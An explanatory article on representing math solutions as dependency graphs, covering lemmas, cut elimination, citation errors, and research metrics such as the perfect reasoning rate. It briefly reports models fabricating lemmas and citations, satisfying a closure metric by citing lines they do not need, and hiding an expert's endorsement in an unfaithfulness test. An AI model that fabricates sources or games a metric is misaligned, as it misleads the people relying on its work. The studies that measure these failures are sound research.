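1. Choose a value for each variable.
2. For each hypothesis, cite an earlier line that states it for those values.
3. Write down the conclusion for those values.

In the repaired form of the atomic step, the lemma is the operation, the chosen values are the arguments, and the lines that state the hypotheses are the premises.

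One example is Pythagoras' theorem: for all points X, Y and Z, if the angle at Z is a right angle, then XZ² + YZ² = XY². A problem might be to find the length DE in a triangle DEF.

| Line | Result | Justification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | DF = 5 | given |
| 2 | EF = 12 | given |
| 3 | the angle at F is a right angle | given |
| 4 | DF² + EF² = DE² | from 3, by Pythagoras with X = D, Y = E, Z = F |
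| 5 | 5² + 12² = DE² | from 1, 2 and 4, by substitution |

So DE is 13. Line 4 depends only on the right angle, not on the two lengths. If the problem had given an angle of 60° at F, line 4 would have no premise. A model that ignored the theorem's hypothesis would still write lines 4 and 5 and answer 13, but the true length would be √109, or about 10.4. Checking only the calculations would miss the error, because all the arithmetic would be correct. To catch it, a checker would have to compare the theorem's hypotheses with the step's premises, which would show that the right angle is missing.

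### Rule or premise

Definition A.1 treats one application of a named lemma as a primitive operation, so the lemma is a rule and has no line of its own. But in the cycling problem, the formula d = vt is a line, and two later steps use it as a premise. In *Proof structures*, Wolfram draws a similar contrast between traditional derivations and his model of proof, in which a lemma becomes a new rule for transforming expressions.

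The graph of the cycling solution has 13 nodes and 14 arrows if the formula is a line, and 12 of each if it is a rule. The choice matters more when a solution proves its own lemma. Suppose a model spends ten lines proving a lemma and then applies it twice. If the lemma is a premise, arrows lead from the last line of the proof to both applications. If it is a rule, those arrows are missing, and the ten lines look unused although the answer depends on them. A program that traced errors along the arrows would also fail to connect a mistake in the proof with the answer. Lemmas proved in the solution should therefore be premises. For a well-known theorem, either choice works as long as the step records which theorem it uses.

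It is not possible, however, to turn every rule into a premise. The classic argument for this is Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, from 1895. It concerns a short argument from Euclid:

- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

Here A is a lemma, and B is the statement that one triangle satisfies its hypothesis. The Tortoise accepts A and B, but not the statement C, "if A and B are true, Z must be true", and challenges Achilles to force it to accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant C. The Tortoise does so once he has written C down, but points out that Z now depends on a further statement D, "if A and B and C are true, Z must be true". E follows in the same way, and months later Achilles is still writing, with a thousand and one steps by the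 Tortoise's count.

The list never ends because the Tortoise turns each rule into another premise, and accepting a premise is different from inferring something from it. In a graph, adding n of these statements would leave Z with n + 2 parents but no operation that derives Z from them. Every system therefore needs at least one rule that is not a line in the derivation. A small set of rules is enough. One rule can apply a general statement to particular values, and modus ponens can then derive the conclusion. The formula d = vt can be a premise only because "apply the formula" remains a rule. In their introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report that nobody published a reply during Carroll's lifetime, but that the dialogue is now a classic in the philosophy of logic.

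### Using a result again

A derivation can reuse an earlier result unchanged, or reuse a general statement with new values. In the cycling problem, "her running speed is r" is an example of the first and d = vt of the second.

*Atomic rules*, the documentation of a format for machine-written proofs, has a separate rule for each case. The rule "ref" returns a stored result unchanged, while "subst" replaces the variables in a result with chosen expressions, for example turning "p(x) or q(y)" into "p(a) or q(y)". The arrows of a graph look the same in both cases, which is another reason to record the arguments of each step.

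If a proof of s steps would otherwise appear u times, storing its result saves (u − 1)s steps, minus the steps that naming it adds. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, calculates these added steps for proofs in Lean and finds that naming a claim shortens the overall proof only if (u − 1)s > u + 1. A claim used twice must therefore have a proof of more than three steps for naming it to shorten the overall proof, and naming a claim used only once never does so.

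A general lemma can save far more steps, even if the derivation never needs the same particular fact twice. Suppose we know P(0), and that for every x, P(x) implies P(x + 1). We want to prove P(1024). The direct derivation takes two steps for each number from 1 to 1,024, or 2,048 in total. To get P(1), for example, we apply the general statement to 0 to get "P(0) implies P(1)", then use modus ponens. Storing results doesn't help, because the derivation uses each of them only once.

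The shorter way first proves a lemma that doubles the size of the jump:

| Line | Result | Justification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | for every x, P(x) implies P(x + 1) | given |
| 2 | P(x) implies P(x + 1) | from 1, applied to x |
| 3 | P(x + 1) implies P(x + 2) | from 1, applied to x + 1 |
| 4 | P(x) implies P(x + 2) | from 2 and 3, by chaining |
| 5 | for every x, P(x) implies P(x + 2) | from 4, because x could be any number |

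Lines 2 to 5 are four new steps. Four more steps of the same kind, starting from line 5, give a jump of 4, and the next four give a jump of 8. Because 1,024 is 2¹⁰, ten rounds are enough, which makes 40 steps. Two more apply the last lemma to 0 and derive P(1024), for a total of 42. (Neither count includes the arithmetic inside the brackets, such as 1 + 1 = 2.)

In general, reaching P(2ⁿ) takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps directly and 4n + 2 with doubling lemmas. For n = 20, the counts are 2,097,152 and 82. Hetzl, Leitsch and colleagues (2014) use essentially this example in *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts*. They point out that a proof without lemmas has to apply the given statement to all 2ⁿ numbers, so rearranging the proof cannot shorten it. They also developed a program that takes a long proof without lemmas and finds lemmas that compress it.

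### What happens without lemmas

Lemmas are never strictly necessary in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "if", "every" and "some". Gerhard Gentzen proved this in the 1930s for a system with a rule called cut. If A follows from some assumptions Γ, and C follows from A and further assumptions Δ, the cut rule gives C from Γ and Δ together. Here A is the lemma, which does not appear in the final statement. Gentzen's cut-elimination theorem shows how to turn any proof with cuts into one without them, by replacing each cut with cuts on simpler statements until none remain. As *Making proofs without Modus Ponens* explains, every formula in the new proof is part of the statement proved, including its assumptions, so the doubling lemmas disappear because they are not part of that statement.

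The new proof can be much longer. In the doubling example the growth is exponential, but Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov found far worse cases around 1980. In Hetzl and colleagues' version, some theorems have proofs of length n with cuts, but no cut-free proof shorter than 2ₙ, where 2₀ = 1 and each later value is 2 raised to the power of the one before. The values begin 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536, and the next has 19,729 digits. *Proof Theory of Quantifier Shifts* (2026) states Orevkov's result as the fact that the size of the smallest cut-free proofs is not bounded by any elementary function, meaning one that grows no faster than some tower of exponentials of fixed height. Growth this fast requires lemmas that mix "for every" and "there is". Lemmas that use only "for every", like the doubling ones, can shorten proofs at most exponentially.

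In 1984, the philosopher George Boolos published an inference that can be derived in a few pages using lemmas. Without lemmas, according to Aryal, the derivation would be too long to write down in the physical universe.

Actual proofs are far from these extremes. Aryal measured the intermediate claims inside Lean proofs from mathlib, a large library written by people, and from 96 projects in OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics. Mathlib's proofs use 74% of their claims exactly once and 25% more than once, while OpenAI's use 82% exactly once and 16% more than once. A claim used once may make a proof easier to follow, but it adds to the length. 13% of mathlib's proofs and 40% of OpenAI's were longer with their intermediate claims than without them.

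OpenAI's proofs also achieved less of the shortening available from naming repeated pieces, 31% against 73% for mathlib. The gap was smaller in proofs that called no automated procedures, at 55% against 86%. The measure counts only identical repetitions, so it would not include the potential savings from introducing a doubling lemma.

Aryal also estimated that replacing every use of a project's own lemmas with their proofs would make the median mathlib project about 2.1 times as long and the median OpenAI project about 2.8 times as long. The difference between the two libraries was not statistically significant.

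### An Olympiad proof as a graph of lemmas

For a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Zhang and colleagues make each node a whole lemma instead of an atomic step. The problem concerns an infinite sequence of numbers, each with at least three proper divisors (divisors other than the number itself). Each number after the first is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the number before it. The task is to find all possible first numbers.

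Let f(N) be the sum of N's three largest proper divisors. Applying f repeatedly to 6 gives a sequence that continues forever, because f(6) = 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. The sequence from 72 also continues forever, because f(72) = 36 + 24 + 18 = 78 and f(78) = 78. The sequence from 24 goes to 26, 16, 14, 10, 8 and 7, then stops because 7 has only one proper divisor.

The valid starting values form a set S. A number is in S if it is not divisible by 5, its factorisation contains an odd number of 2s, say 2k + 1, and it contains at least k + 1 factors of 3. The graph comes from a solution by Claude Opus 4.6 and has these nodes:

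| Node | Content |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | definitions of f, a valid starting value and S |
| 2 | f(N) = N(1/p + 1/q + 1/r), where p, q and r are N's three smallest divisors above 1 |
| 3 | 1/a + 1/b + 1/c = 1 with a < b < c only for 2, 3 and 6 |
| 4 | f(N) = N exactly when N has one factor of 2, at least one factor of 3 and no factor of 5 |
| 5 | odd numbers stay odd and get smaller |
| 6 | if N is divisible by 12 but not by 5, then f(N) = 13N/12, which has two fewer 2s and one fewer 3 |
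| 7 | every number in S is valid |
| 8 | a number outside S never leads into S |
| 9 | every number outside S eventually fails |
| L | the valid starting values are exactly the numbers in S |
| L′ | (wrong) the valid starting values are exactly the numbers with f(N) = N |

The correct answer requires both branches. One leads to node 7. If N is in S, applying node 6 k times leaves exactly one factor of 2 and at least one factor of 3, so by node 4 the sequence stays constant from then on. For 72, this takes one application. The other branch leads to node 9 and rules out every other N by contradiction. If a sequence outside S went on forever, it would have a smallest number, but the sequence would eventually have to go below it.

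The wrong ending, L′, comes from stopping after nodes 2, 3 and 4. These lemmas correctly identify all the fixed points, the numbers with f(N) = N, which a solver could easily mistake for the complete answer. 72 is also valid, though it is not a fixed point. Every lemma behind L′ is true and the solution may use them all, so the graph may have no unused lines. The error is in the last inference, where the solver assumes without proof that every valid starting value is a fixed point. Zhang and colleagues present this as a mistake a model might make, not one they observed.

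They prefer lemmas here because a long list of algebraic steps would obscure the difference between finding the fixed points and finding all valid starting values. The lemma graph shows that L′ skips a whole branch. The graph suits readers who want to understand the proof, but its coarse steps are harder to check. Node 9 alone covers several cases. Node 7 uses node 6 repeatedly with different numbers, which a single arrow can't show.

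Even the statements of the lemmas need care. Node 6 excludes multiples of 5, but the three smallest divisors above 1 of any multiple of 12 are 2, 3 and 4, so the formula also holds for 60, where 30 + 20 + 15 = 65. A strict rule check would reject applying node 6 to 60, which could matter in the second branch because it covers multiples of 5. One way to get both clarity and detail is to keep the lemma graph as an overview and give each lemma's proof its own graph of atomic steps.

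### Errors in citing lemmas

A model can cite a lemma incorrectly by omitting a hypothesis or misstating the conclusion. The lemma may also not exist, or it may only restate the goal.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, counted some of these errors. Their test has 245 proof problems from university courses, textbooks, a student contest and doctoral qualifying exams. The prompt lets models cite only well-known results, ideally famous enough to have a Wikipedia page, and an automatic verifier judges the proofs. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, failed on 94 problems. In 12 of these (13%), the main fault was an "assumption error", meaning that the proof added a condition that the problem did not give or used a theorem without establishing its hypotheses. A much smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, failed on 177 problems, with assumption errors as the main fault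 in a similar share, 17 (10%). Faulty reasoning was a more common cause of failure than assumption errors for both models, and so was bad strategy for GPT-5.5.

Kong and colleagues print a model's attempt to prove that, among smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. The model showed that a shortest curve would have to be a circle, and concluded that the circle is the shortest. This conclusion follows only if a shortest curve exists, which the model had not proved. The expert reviewer marked this as a fatal error.

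Invented lemmas seem to be more common in research mathematics. *QED* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for open problems, reports made-up theorem statements, wrong attributions and sources that do not contain the cited result. Without a separate program to check citations, a "high percentage" of those by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had at least one of these faults. Kong and colleagues count failed proofs, not citations, so the figures can't be compared directly. But it would make sense for invented lemmas to be rarer in their study, because models have seen famous theorems many times and the study's prompt discourages obscure ones. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) also identifies fabricated citations as a recurring problem, based on mathematicians' comments on AI answers to ten research questions. Its own experiment used only eight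 proofs, too few to estimate a rate.

A lemma that is equivalent to the goal makes the argument circular. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) defines circular reasoning to include open or hidden use of the conclusion or an equivalent statement. In an example from Kong and colleagues, a model has to prove that a relation is a partial order, a ranking in which some items may not be comparable. This requires antisymmetry, meaning that two different items can't each rank at least as high as the other. The model derives antisymmetry from the claim that the relation has no cycles, which in that setting is equivalent to what it has to prove.

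A dependency graph can easily miss this circularity. If the model presents the lemma as a known fact, the lemma has no parents, so no path of arrows leads from the goal back to itself. The canonical form doesn't help either, since it treats equivalent statements as different if their surface claims differ. An entailment check on the last step would succeed, because the goal does follow from the lemma. To find the problem, a checker has to require a proof of the lemma.

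Some developers ask models to find lemmas themselves. A prompt in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) tells the model to look first for the smallest intermediate claims that would make the problem easy. If the model can't prove one of them, it must find another route or report the gap.

Proof assistants such as Lean enforce the requirement by treating a lemma as a function whose inputs include proofs of its hypotheses. In Aryal's example, the transitivity lemma takes proofs of a ≤ b and b ≤ c and returns a proof of a ≤ c. Given only the first proof, it would return a proof of "if b ≤ c, then a ≤ c", which Lean would reject wherever the derivation needs a ≤ c. If a model reproduces a lemma incorrectly from memory, the error can't affect the result, because Lean uses the statement in its library. If the lemma doesn't exist, Lean reports an unknown name. A lemma equivalent to the goal needs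 its own proof, which can't rely on a theorem not yet proved.

Models still invent lemmas when they write Lean. *MA-ProofBench* (2026) examined failed proofs in mathematical analysis and found that the main causes were unfinished proofs and faulty references to mathlib. Some of these references gave incomplete names for real theorems, and others were guesses based on the library's naming style. Such a guess makes a Lean proof fail but may go unnoticed in a prose proof.

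Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", for a missing proof, so anyone relying on a Lean proof should check that it contains none. The lemma that Lean checked may also differ from the one in the accompanying paper. Aryal describes an example from OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that one estimate in the paper requires four additional derivatives, but the Lean result it cites uses five. They treat this mismatch as separate from whether the paper's argument is correct.

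## The dependency graph and steps that are never used

Once each step lists its premises, the steps form a graph, with an arrow from each premise to the step that uses it. The graph shows which steps are never used. Zhang and colleagues base their main measure of reasoning on these unused steps.

### The generation rule

A problem's dependency graph contains all the steps a model might take, including wrong ones, and its sinks are the possible final answers. A solution's graph contains only the steps the model wrote.

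For the logarithm problem, the larger graph has eleven nodes. Nine are the lines of the correct solution, and the other two are the false claim that every k gives two solutions and the wrong answer, 0. In Zhang and colleagues' model, writing a solution means moving through this graph under three rules:

1. The first step is a source, taken from the question.
2. A step v may come next only if all its parents have already appeared and v has not. After the steps v₁, …, vₜ₋₁, the allowed steps are those with pa(v) ⊆ {v₁, …, vₜ₋₁} and v ∉ {v₁, …, vₜ₋₁}, where pa(v) is the set of v's parents.
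3. The solution ends when it reaches a sink.

The language model supplies the probabilities of the allowed steps, and all other steps have probability zero. For example, x = 1 ± √k can't appear until (x − 1)² = k has appeared.

The experiments don't test the second rule. The prompt lets a step cite only lower-numbered steps, so any solution in the right format obeys the rule. The model is also hard to reconcile with the assumption that each step is correct. Correct steps from true givens can't lead to a wrong answer, so every path to 0 must contain an incorrect step.

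### Closed graphs and perfect reasoning

A solution is logically closed if every node except the final answer has at least one outgoing arrow. (The printed formula leaves out the exception, but the text includes it. Without it no solution could qualify, since nothing comes after the last line.) If a closed solution also has the right answer, Zhang and colleagues call it perfect reasoning. The perfect reasoning rate, or PRR, is the probability that a sampled solution passes both tests:

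PRR = E[δ_close × δ_final]

Here δ_close is 1 for a closed solution and 0 otherwise, δ_final is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over the model's possible solutions.

If the answer is the only sink, closure guarantees that every other line is an ancestor of the answer. Each of those lines has an arrow to a later line, so a path from any of them can continue until it reaches the answer. It must eventually get there because line numbers rise with each move. Conversely, if every other line is an ancestor of the answer, then each has an outgoing arrow by definition, so none of them is a sink.

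When a graph is not closed, the number of unused lines can understate how much of the reasoning didn't contribute to the answer. Suppose a model writes ten lines on an approach and then abandons it. If each of the first nine leads to the next, only the tenth has no outgoing arrow and counts as unused. But all ten are off-path, meaning that no path of arrows connects them to the answer.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the PRR with a problem that has one given and two chains of steps, one ending in the right answer and the other in a wrong answer. Each chain has L steps, counting the given. At each step, the solver continues either chain with probability 1/2. By symmetry, it gets the right answer half the time. To produce a perfect solution, it has to choose the right chain all L − 1 times, so PRR = (1/2)^(L−1). For L = 3, this is 1/4, and half of the correct solutions are closed. For L =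 11, it is 1/1,024, and one in 512 correct solutions is closed.

This solver's search is unusually aimless, because its choice at each step doesn't depend on which chain it was following. If it stayed on its current chain with probability 95%, the rate for L = 11 would be ½ × 0.95⁹, or about 32%. The rate would still decline exponentially with L, but much more slowly.

### Results on competition problems

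Zhang and colleagues tested five models on the 2025 AIME, BRUMO and HMMT mathematics competitions. For every problem, each model wrote 32 solutions in the DAG-Math format after seeing four examples. The table shows the results for AIME. The fourth column is the perfect reasoning rate divided by the share of correct answers.

| Model | Correct answers | Perfect reasoning | Closed, among correct | Average steps, among correct |
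| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.4% | 17.0% | 32% | 30.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 43.1% | 15.8% | 37% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 37.4% | 15.9% | 43% | 21.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.5% | 20.9% | 69% | 17.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.5% | 16.8% | 63% | 15.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash gave twice as many correct answers as GPT-4.1, but the two had almost the same perfect reasoning rate. The pattern was similar in the other competitions. On HMMT, the share of correct answers ranged from 11.8% to 38.5%, while the perfect reasoning rate stayed between 5.6% and 7.5%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that searching raises a model's answer score, but that the models have much the same underlying ability to reason perfectly.

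They repeated the AIME test with 128 solutions per problem for four of the models. The gap between the share of correct answers and the perfect reasoning rate was 36.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash (95% confidence interval 34.7 to 37.8) and 9.0 points for GPT-4.1. They stress that no interval includes zero, but the size of the gap is more informative. There was little doubt that a gap would exist, because the perfect reasoning rate can't exceed the share of correct answers and falls below it as soon as one correct solution has an unused step.

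Thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before writing its solution, raised both rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of correct answers rose from 52.4% to 64.0%, and its rate of perfect reasoning rose from 17.0% to 35.9%. For Flash-Lite, the rates rose from 37.4% to 49.2% and from 15.9% to 24.5%, respectively.

Newer models have since overtaken all five, so these results say more about the measure than about what models can do now.

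### Eight unused steps in the heptagon problem

Zhang and colleagues examine one AIME problem in detail. In triangle ABC, points A, D, E and B lie in that order on side AB, with AD = 4, DE = 16 and EB = 8. Points A, F, G and C lie in that order on side AC, with AF = 13, FG = 52 and GC = 26. M is the reflection of D through F, and N is the reflection of G through E. Quadrilateral DEGF has area 288. The task is to find the area of heptagon AFNBCEM.

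The answer is 588, and Gemini 2.5 Flash found it in 4 of 32 attempts. One of the four solutions has 33 steps, of which eight have no outgoing arrow:

| Step | Content | Why no later step cites it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A, D, E, B lie in that order | later steps rely on it without citing it |
| 8 | A, F, G, C lie in that order | later steps rely on it without citing it |
| 6 | DB = 24 | not needed |
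| 13 | FC = 78 | not needed |
| 16 | triangles AFM and ADF have equal areas | step 25 derives it again |
| 18 | E is the midpoint of GN | step 17 already implies it |
| 26 | AFM has area 12 | the model changed its method |
| 30 | BEN has area 120 | the model changed its method |

The model had found that triangle ABC has area 588. Removing triangles ADF and BEG from ABC and adding AFM and BEN, which have the same areas as the two triangles removed, gives the heptagon. After step 30, the model needed only one more calculation, 588 − 12 − 120 + 12 + 120 = 588. Instead, it assigned coordinates to the points in step 31 and applied the shoelace formula, which computes a polygon's area from the coordinates of its corners.

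Judging by their content, steps 24, 25 and 27 to 29 are used only to derive the two abandoned areas. With these five, thirteen steps are off-path, although only eight count as unused.

All eight unused steps are true. The most serious gap in the solution is in step 31, which counts as used. It places A at (0, 0), B at (28, 0) and C at (0, 42), which makes AC = 42, but AC = 91 by step 14. The answer is still right, because slanting and stretching can turn the real triangle into this one without changing any areas, midpoints or proportions along a line. The solution needed to include this justification, and a strict checker would reject step 31 without it. Closure doesn't detect the problem because the next step uses the coordinates.

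### Search or inference

Zhang and colleagues say that closure helps distinguish "genuine logical inference" from "merely searching among possible solutions". Two of the four correct heptagon solutions involved this kind of search. One is the solution above, and the other has 121 steps and goes through several approaches before reaching one that works. The other two used a single method throughout, but still left facts such as steps 1 and 8 uncited. Four solutions are too few to estimate how often search causes unused steps, but they show that it isn't the only cause.

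Closure also does not test whether the steps are valid. In the ticket problem, 3 × 8 = 26 leads to 30 − 26 = 6, every line contributes to the answer, and the answer is correct. The solution therefore counts as perfect reasoning, although both calculations are wrong. Zhang and colleagues leave such errors to other tools, which is reasonable, but the rates they report do not include a check for them.

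An unused remark is not an error. A careful solver might find an area by two methods to see whether they agree. Unless the final step cites both results, the second goes unused, and the solution fails the test because of the extra check.

A model can also search without leaving unused steps if it searches before it writes the solution. With thinking mode on, the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's correct solutions that were closed rose from 32% to 56%. The model may have reasoned more directly, or it may only have moved its exploration out of the final text. Zhang and colleagues evaluate only the text the model presents as its solution, so their measure can't distinguish between these explanations.

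The number of steps matters too, since a longer solution has more chances to include one that goes unused. If each step before the answer had the same independent chance of being useful, that chance would have to be about 96.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 97.0% for GPT-4.1 to match the table. These rates are close, so most of the difference in closure between the two models could come from the length of their solutions. Search could still play a part, since it would itself make solutions longer. Gemini also solved more of the problems, presumably including harder ones. Length doesn't explain every difference between models, however. Qwen3-30B's correct solutions were about as long as GPT-4.1 mini's, but only 37% of them were closed, compared with 69% for GPT-4.1 mini.

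Zhang and colleagues also find that wrong solutions branch more. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's AIME solutions, the most heavily used step had an average of 8.6 outgoing arrows when the answer was wrong, 5.5 when it was right and 3.6 when the reasoning was perfect. They suggest that failures come from speculative branching. Their finding that graphs for harder problems are "sparser" adds little. They define density as the number of arrows divided by the largest number possible, so if steps have about 1.3 premises on average, whatever the difficulty, density has to fall as the number of steps grows.

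Finally, the prompt includes instructions to ensure closure and leave out irrelevant steps. The perfect reasoning rate therefore partly measures how well a model follows formatting instructions, and a model can comply by citing lines it doesn't need.

### Free text and the choice of extractor

To test how much the format matters, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 solve the AIME problems in ordinary prose, without asking it for premises or closure. GPT-4.1 itself, Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode, and o4-mini then each extracted graphs from these solutions and from the solutions in the DAG-Math format.

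| Measure | Free text | DAG-Math format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of steps | 40.3 | 17.8 |
| Correct answers | 25.7% | 26.5% |
| Perfect reasoning, graph by GPT-4.1 | 10.4% | 16.8% |
| Perfect reasoning, graph by Gemini | 7.8% | 14.7% |
| Perfect reasoning, graph by o4-mini | 4.7% | 11.4% |
| Area under the curve, by extractor | 24.7%, 24.1%, 23.8% | 25.5%, 25.3%, 24.9% |

The perfect reasoning rate for the same free-text solutions more than halves when o4-mini extracts the graph instead of GPT-4.1. Zhang and colleagues also compute a score that relaxes the closure test. For each threshold from 0% to 100%, they find the share of solutions that reach the right answer and use at least that proportion of their steps. The score is the area under the resulting curve, which starts at the share of correct answers and ends at the perfect reasoning rate. In response to the drop, they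 say that this area hardly changes between the two extractors, and they take its stability as evidence that closure is an objective property of a solution.

But this score depends almost entirely on answer accuracy, which the extractor can't affect. The area equals the average proportion of used steps over all solutions, counting a wrong answer as zero. Dividing it by the proportion of correct answers (25.7%) shows that an average correct free-text solution used about 96% of its steps according to GPT-4.1 and 93% according to o4-mini. In a 40-step solution, that is roughly two unused steps versus three. This difference barely changes the area but can greatly change the perfect reasoning rate.

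The similar structure of the graphs across extractors doesn't settle the matter either, because two graphs can match on features such as the number of arrows and still differ in which steps are unused. A single missing arrow is enough to break closure. Zhang and colleagues inspected ten solutions whose graphs were closed when GPT-4.1 extracted them but not when another model did, and judged GPT-4.1's graphs better. They suggest that a model is well placed to identify the dependencies in its own writing. The sample was small, and it left out solutions whose graphs were closed only when the other model extracted them.

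They also reply that the format strengthens a pattern already present in free text rather than creating it. The table partly supports this. The prompts for extracting graphs contain no request for closure, yet both outside extractors found perfect reasoning more often in the formatted solutions. GPT-4.1 must therefore have written fewer loose steps, not merely added citations to close the graph. Rewording the prompt also made little difference, with rates of 16.5% and 15.8% for two variants and 16.8% for the original. But both variants still included a request for closure, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the format and how much from that request.

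### Alternative premises and hypergraphs

Some disagreement between extractors is unavoidable, because a step can have several minimal sets of premises. In the problem about pens, lines 1 to 3 give the total of 30 pens, the 12 red pens and the 18 blue pens, and line 4 (6 more blue pens than red) follows from any two of them. The solution is closed if line 4 cites lines 2 and 3, but not if it cites lines 1 and 2, because line 3 is then unused.

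If the graph had arrows from all three lines, line 4 would appear to need all of them. A hypergraph avoids this because each of its edges, called hyperedges, connects a set of premises to one conclusion, and several hyperedges can lead to the same conclusion. Line 4 would have the hyperedges {1, 2} → 4, {1, 3} → 4 and {2, 3} → 4, and the premises in any one of them are enough to derive it.

This separates two properties that an ordinary graph confuses. A line is useful if some derivation of the answer uses it, and necessary if every derivation does. Line 3 is useful but not necessary. The distinction also helps with tracing errors, since lines 1 and 2 would still support line 4 if line 3 were wrong. In the heptagon problem, the answer could have one hyperedge from the five areas and another from the coordinates, and the graph would correctly show two independent routes to 588.

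### Comparing a solution with the shortest proof

Opedal, Zengaffinen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Efficient Reasoners?*, use a hypergraph to find out how many unnecessary inferences models make. Their program generates word problems from a small set of rules about who has how many of what. For example, "Ryan has 5 cats" and "Eleanor has 3 more cats than Ryan" lead to "Eleanor has 8 cats". Because the program builds each problem around a shortest proof, it can compare that proof with the model's:

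efficiency = nodes in the shortest proof ÷ nodes in the model's proof

The shortest proof about Eleanor's cats has three nodes. If a model also restated two facts about dogs and worked out how many dogs Eleanor has, its proof would have six nodes and an efficiency of 50%. Efficiency counts inferences rather than words, so wordiness doesn't lower the score of a direct solution. It is also stricter than closure in one respect, because a solution that adds 7 to both sides of an equation and later subtracts it may use every step without being the shortest.

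Opedal and colleagues generated 500 problems and added irrelevant facts to them, either a single fact, a group of facts that together led to an irrelevant conclusion, or three such groups. Control problems had just as many facts, but all of them were necessary. The prompts included five examples of shortest proofs. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | Original problem | One irrelevant fact | Three irrelevant groups | Control for three groups |
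| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.0% | 60.8% | 41.0% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 52.8% | 43.4% | 23.5% | 30.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 62.2% | 50.1% | 65.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 98.2% | 97.6% | 98.6% |

Every model did worse on problems with three irrelevant groups than on controls of the same length, even though the controls needed longer proofs. So length alone doesn't explain the lower scores. The effect was large for the three weaker models, but DeepSeek-R1, the strongest of the four, scored less than two points lower than on the original problems.

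When the models solved a problem, they usually derived most of the intermediate results they needed, along with many they didn't. On problems where about half the facts were irrelevant, more than half of the results they wrote were irrelevant. A program that derived everything it could might do about as badly. The models made more unnecessary inferences when the irrelevant facts mentioned the same person or object as the question. Opedal and colleagues suggest that models sometimes judge relevance by shared words. This is a sensible shortcut in ordinary problems, but these problems were designed to make it fail.

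This method needs a known shortest proof and text that a program can parse, so it would be hard to apply to competition solutions.

### How much the model relies on off-path steps

An off-path step may be an idle remark or the start of a long detour. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, weight each step by how strongly it depends on the text before it. They compare the probabilities a model gives to the words of a step when it can see all the earlier steps with those it gives when it can see only the question. A large difference means that the step depends heavily on earlier reasoning. Inefficiency is the share of this dependence that belongs to off-path steps:

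inefficiency = dependence of off-path steps ÷ dependence of all steps and the answer

Suppose three steps have dependences of 2, 1 and 3, and the answer has 4. If only the second step is off-path, the inefficiency is 1/10, or 10%. A language model extracts the graph. Liu and colleagues call it a hypergraph, but it keeps only one minimal set of premises for each step, so it can't represent alternative sets.

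They tested the measure by changing the prompt. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B, which Zhang and colleagues also used, on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of questions that require combining several facts.

| Problems | Ordinary prompt | Told to avoid redundancy | Told to expand off-path steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 35.6% | 17.7% | 48.5% |
| Omni-MATH-2 | 30.7% | 19.0% | 38.5% |
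| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 55.3% | 17.3% | 57.6% |

The scores moved in the expected directions, but for the last column Liu and colleagues used responses that had more words in off-path steps, so part of the increase was built into the test. With the ordinary prompt, off-path steps made up 23% of the text of the MATH solutions but 36% of the dependence. The model therefore drew on its earlier reasoning to write these steps, so they were more than idle remarks.

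Liu and colleagues also measured how much of the dependence comes from outside a step's premises. For Qwen3-30B on MATH, about 18% did, so a step's wording can depend on lines that its content doesn't need. They call this unfaithfulness. When they gave the model its own earlier answer, said that an expert had endorsed it and told the model not to mention this, the unfaithfulness score for the final answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0%.

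Inefficiency was not consistently related to whether the answer was correct. Liu and colleagues also deleted the off-path steps from finished solutions and had the models produce their answers again. In eight of ten combinations of model and dataset, accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point. The models evidently did not need the deleted steps to produce an answer from a finished solution. Those steps may still have helped the model write the remaining ones, because they were in its context at the time.

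Fine-tuning gives somewhat better evidence on this point, because the trained model has to write whole solutions itself. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on its own correct MATH solutions, which raised its accuracy from 75.7% to 78.2% and its inefficiency from 13.3% to 16.8%. When they removed the off-path steps from the training solutions, accuracy was again 78.2% and inefficiency fell to 10.0%. The model could therefore omit some off-path steps without losing accuracy, though it still produced most of them.

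## Checking steps by machine

Once a step lists its premises, rule and result, a program can check it. The program can use a solver to test whether the premises imply the result, compare the step with its stated rule, or use another language model to judge the step.

### Entailment checks, rule checks and model judgements

An entailment check works by refutation. The program gives an SMT solver the premises and the negation of the result, and the solver looks for values that make all of them true. If no such values exist, the formulas are unsatisfiable and the result follows from the premises. If the solver finds such values, they are a counterexample. Sometimes the solver can't determine whether such values exist. For the step from x² = 9 to x = 3, the solver looks for a number with x² = 9 and x ≠ 3, and finds −3.

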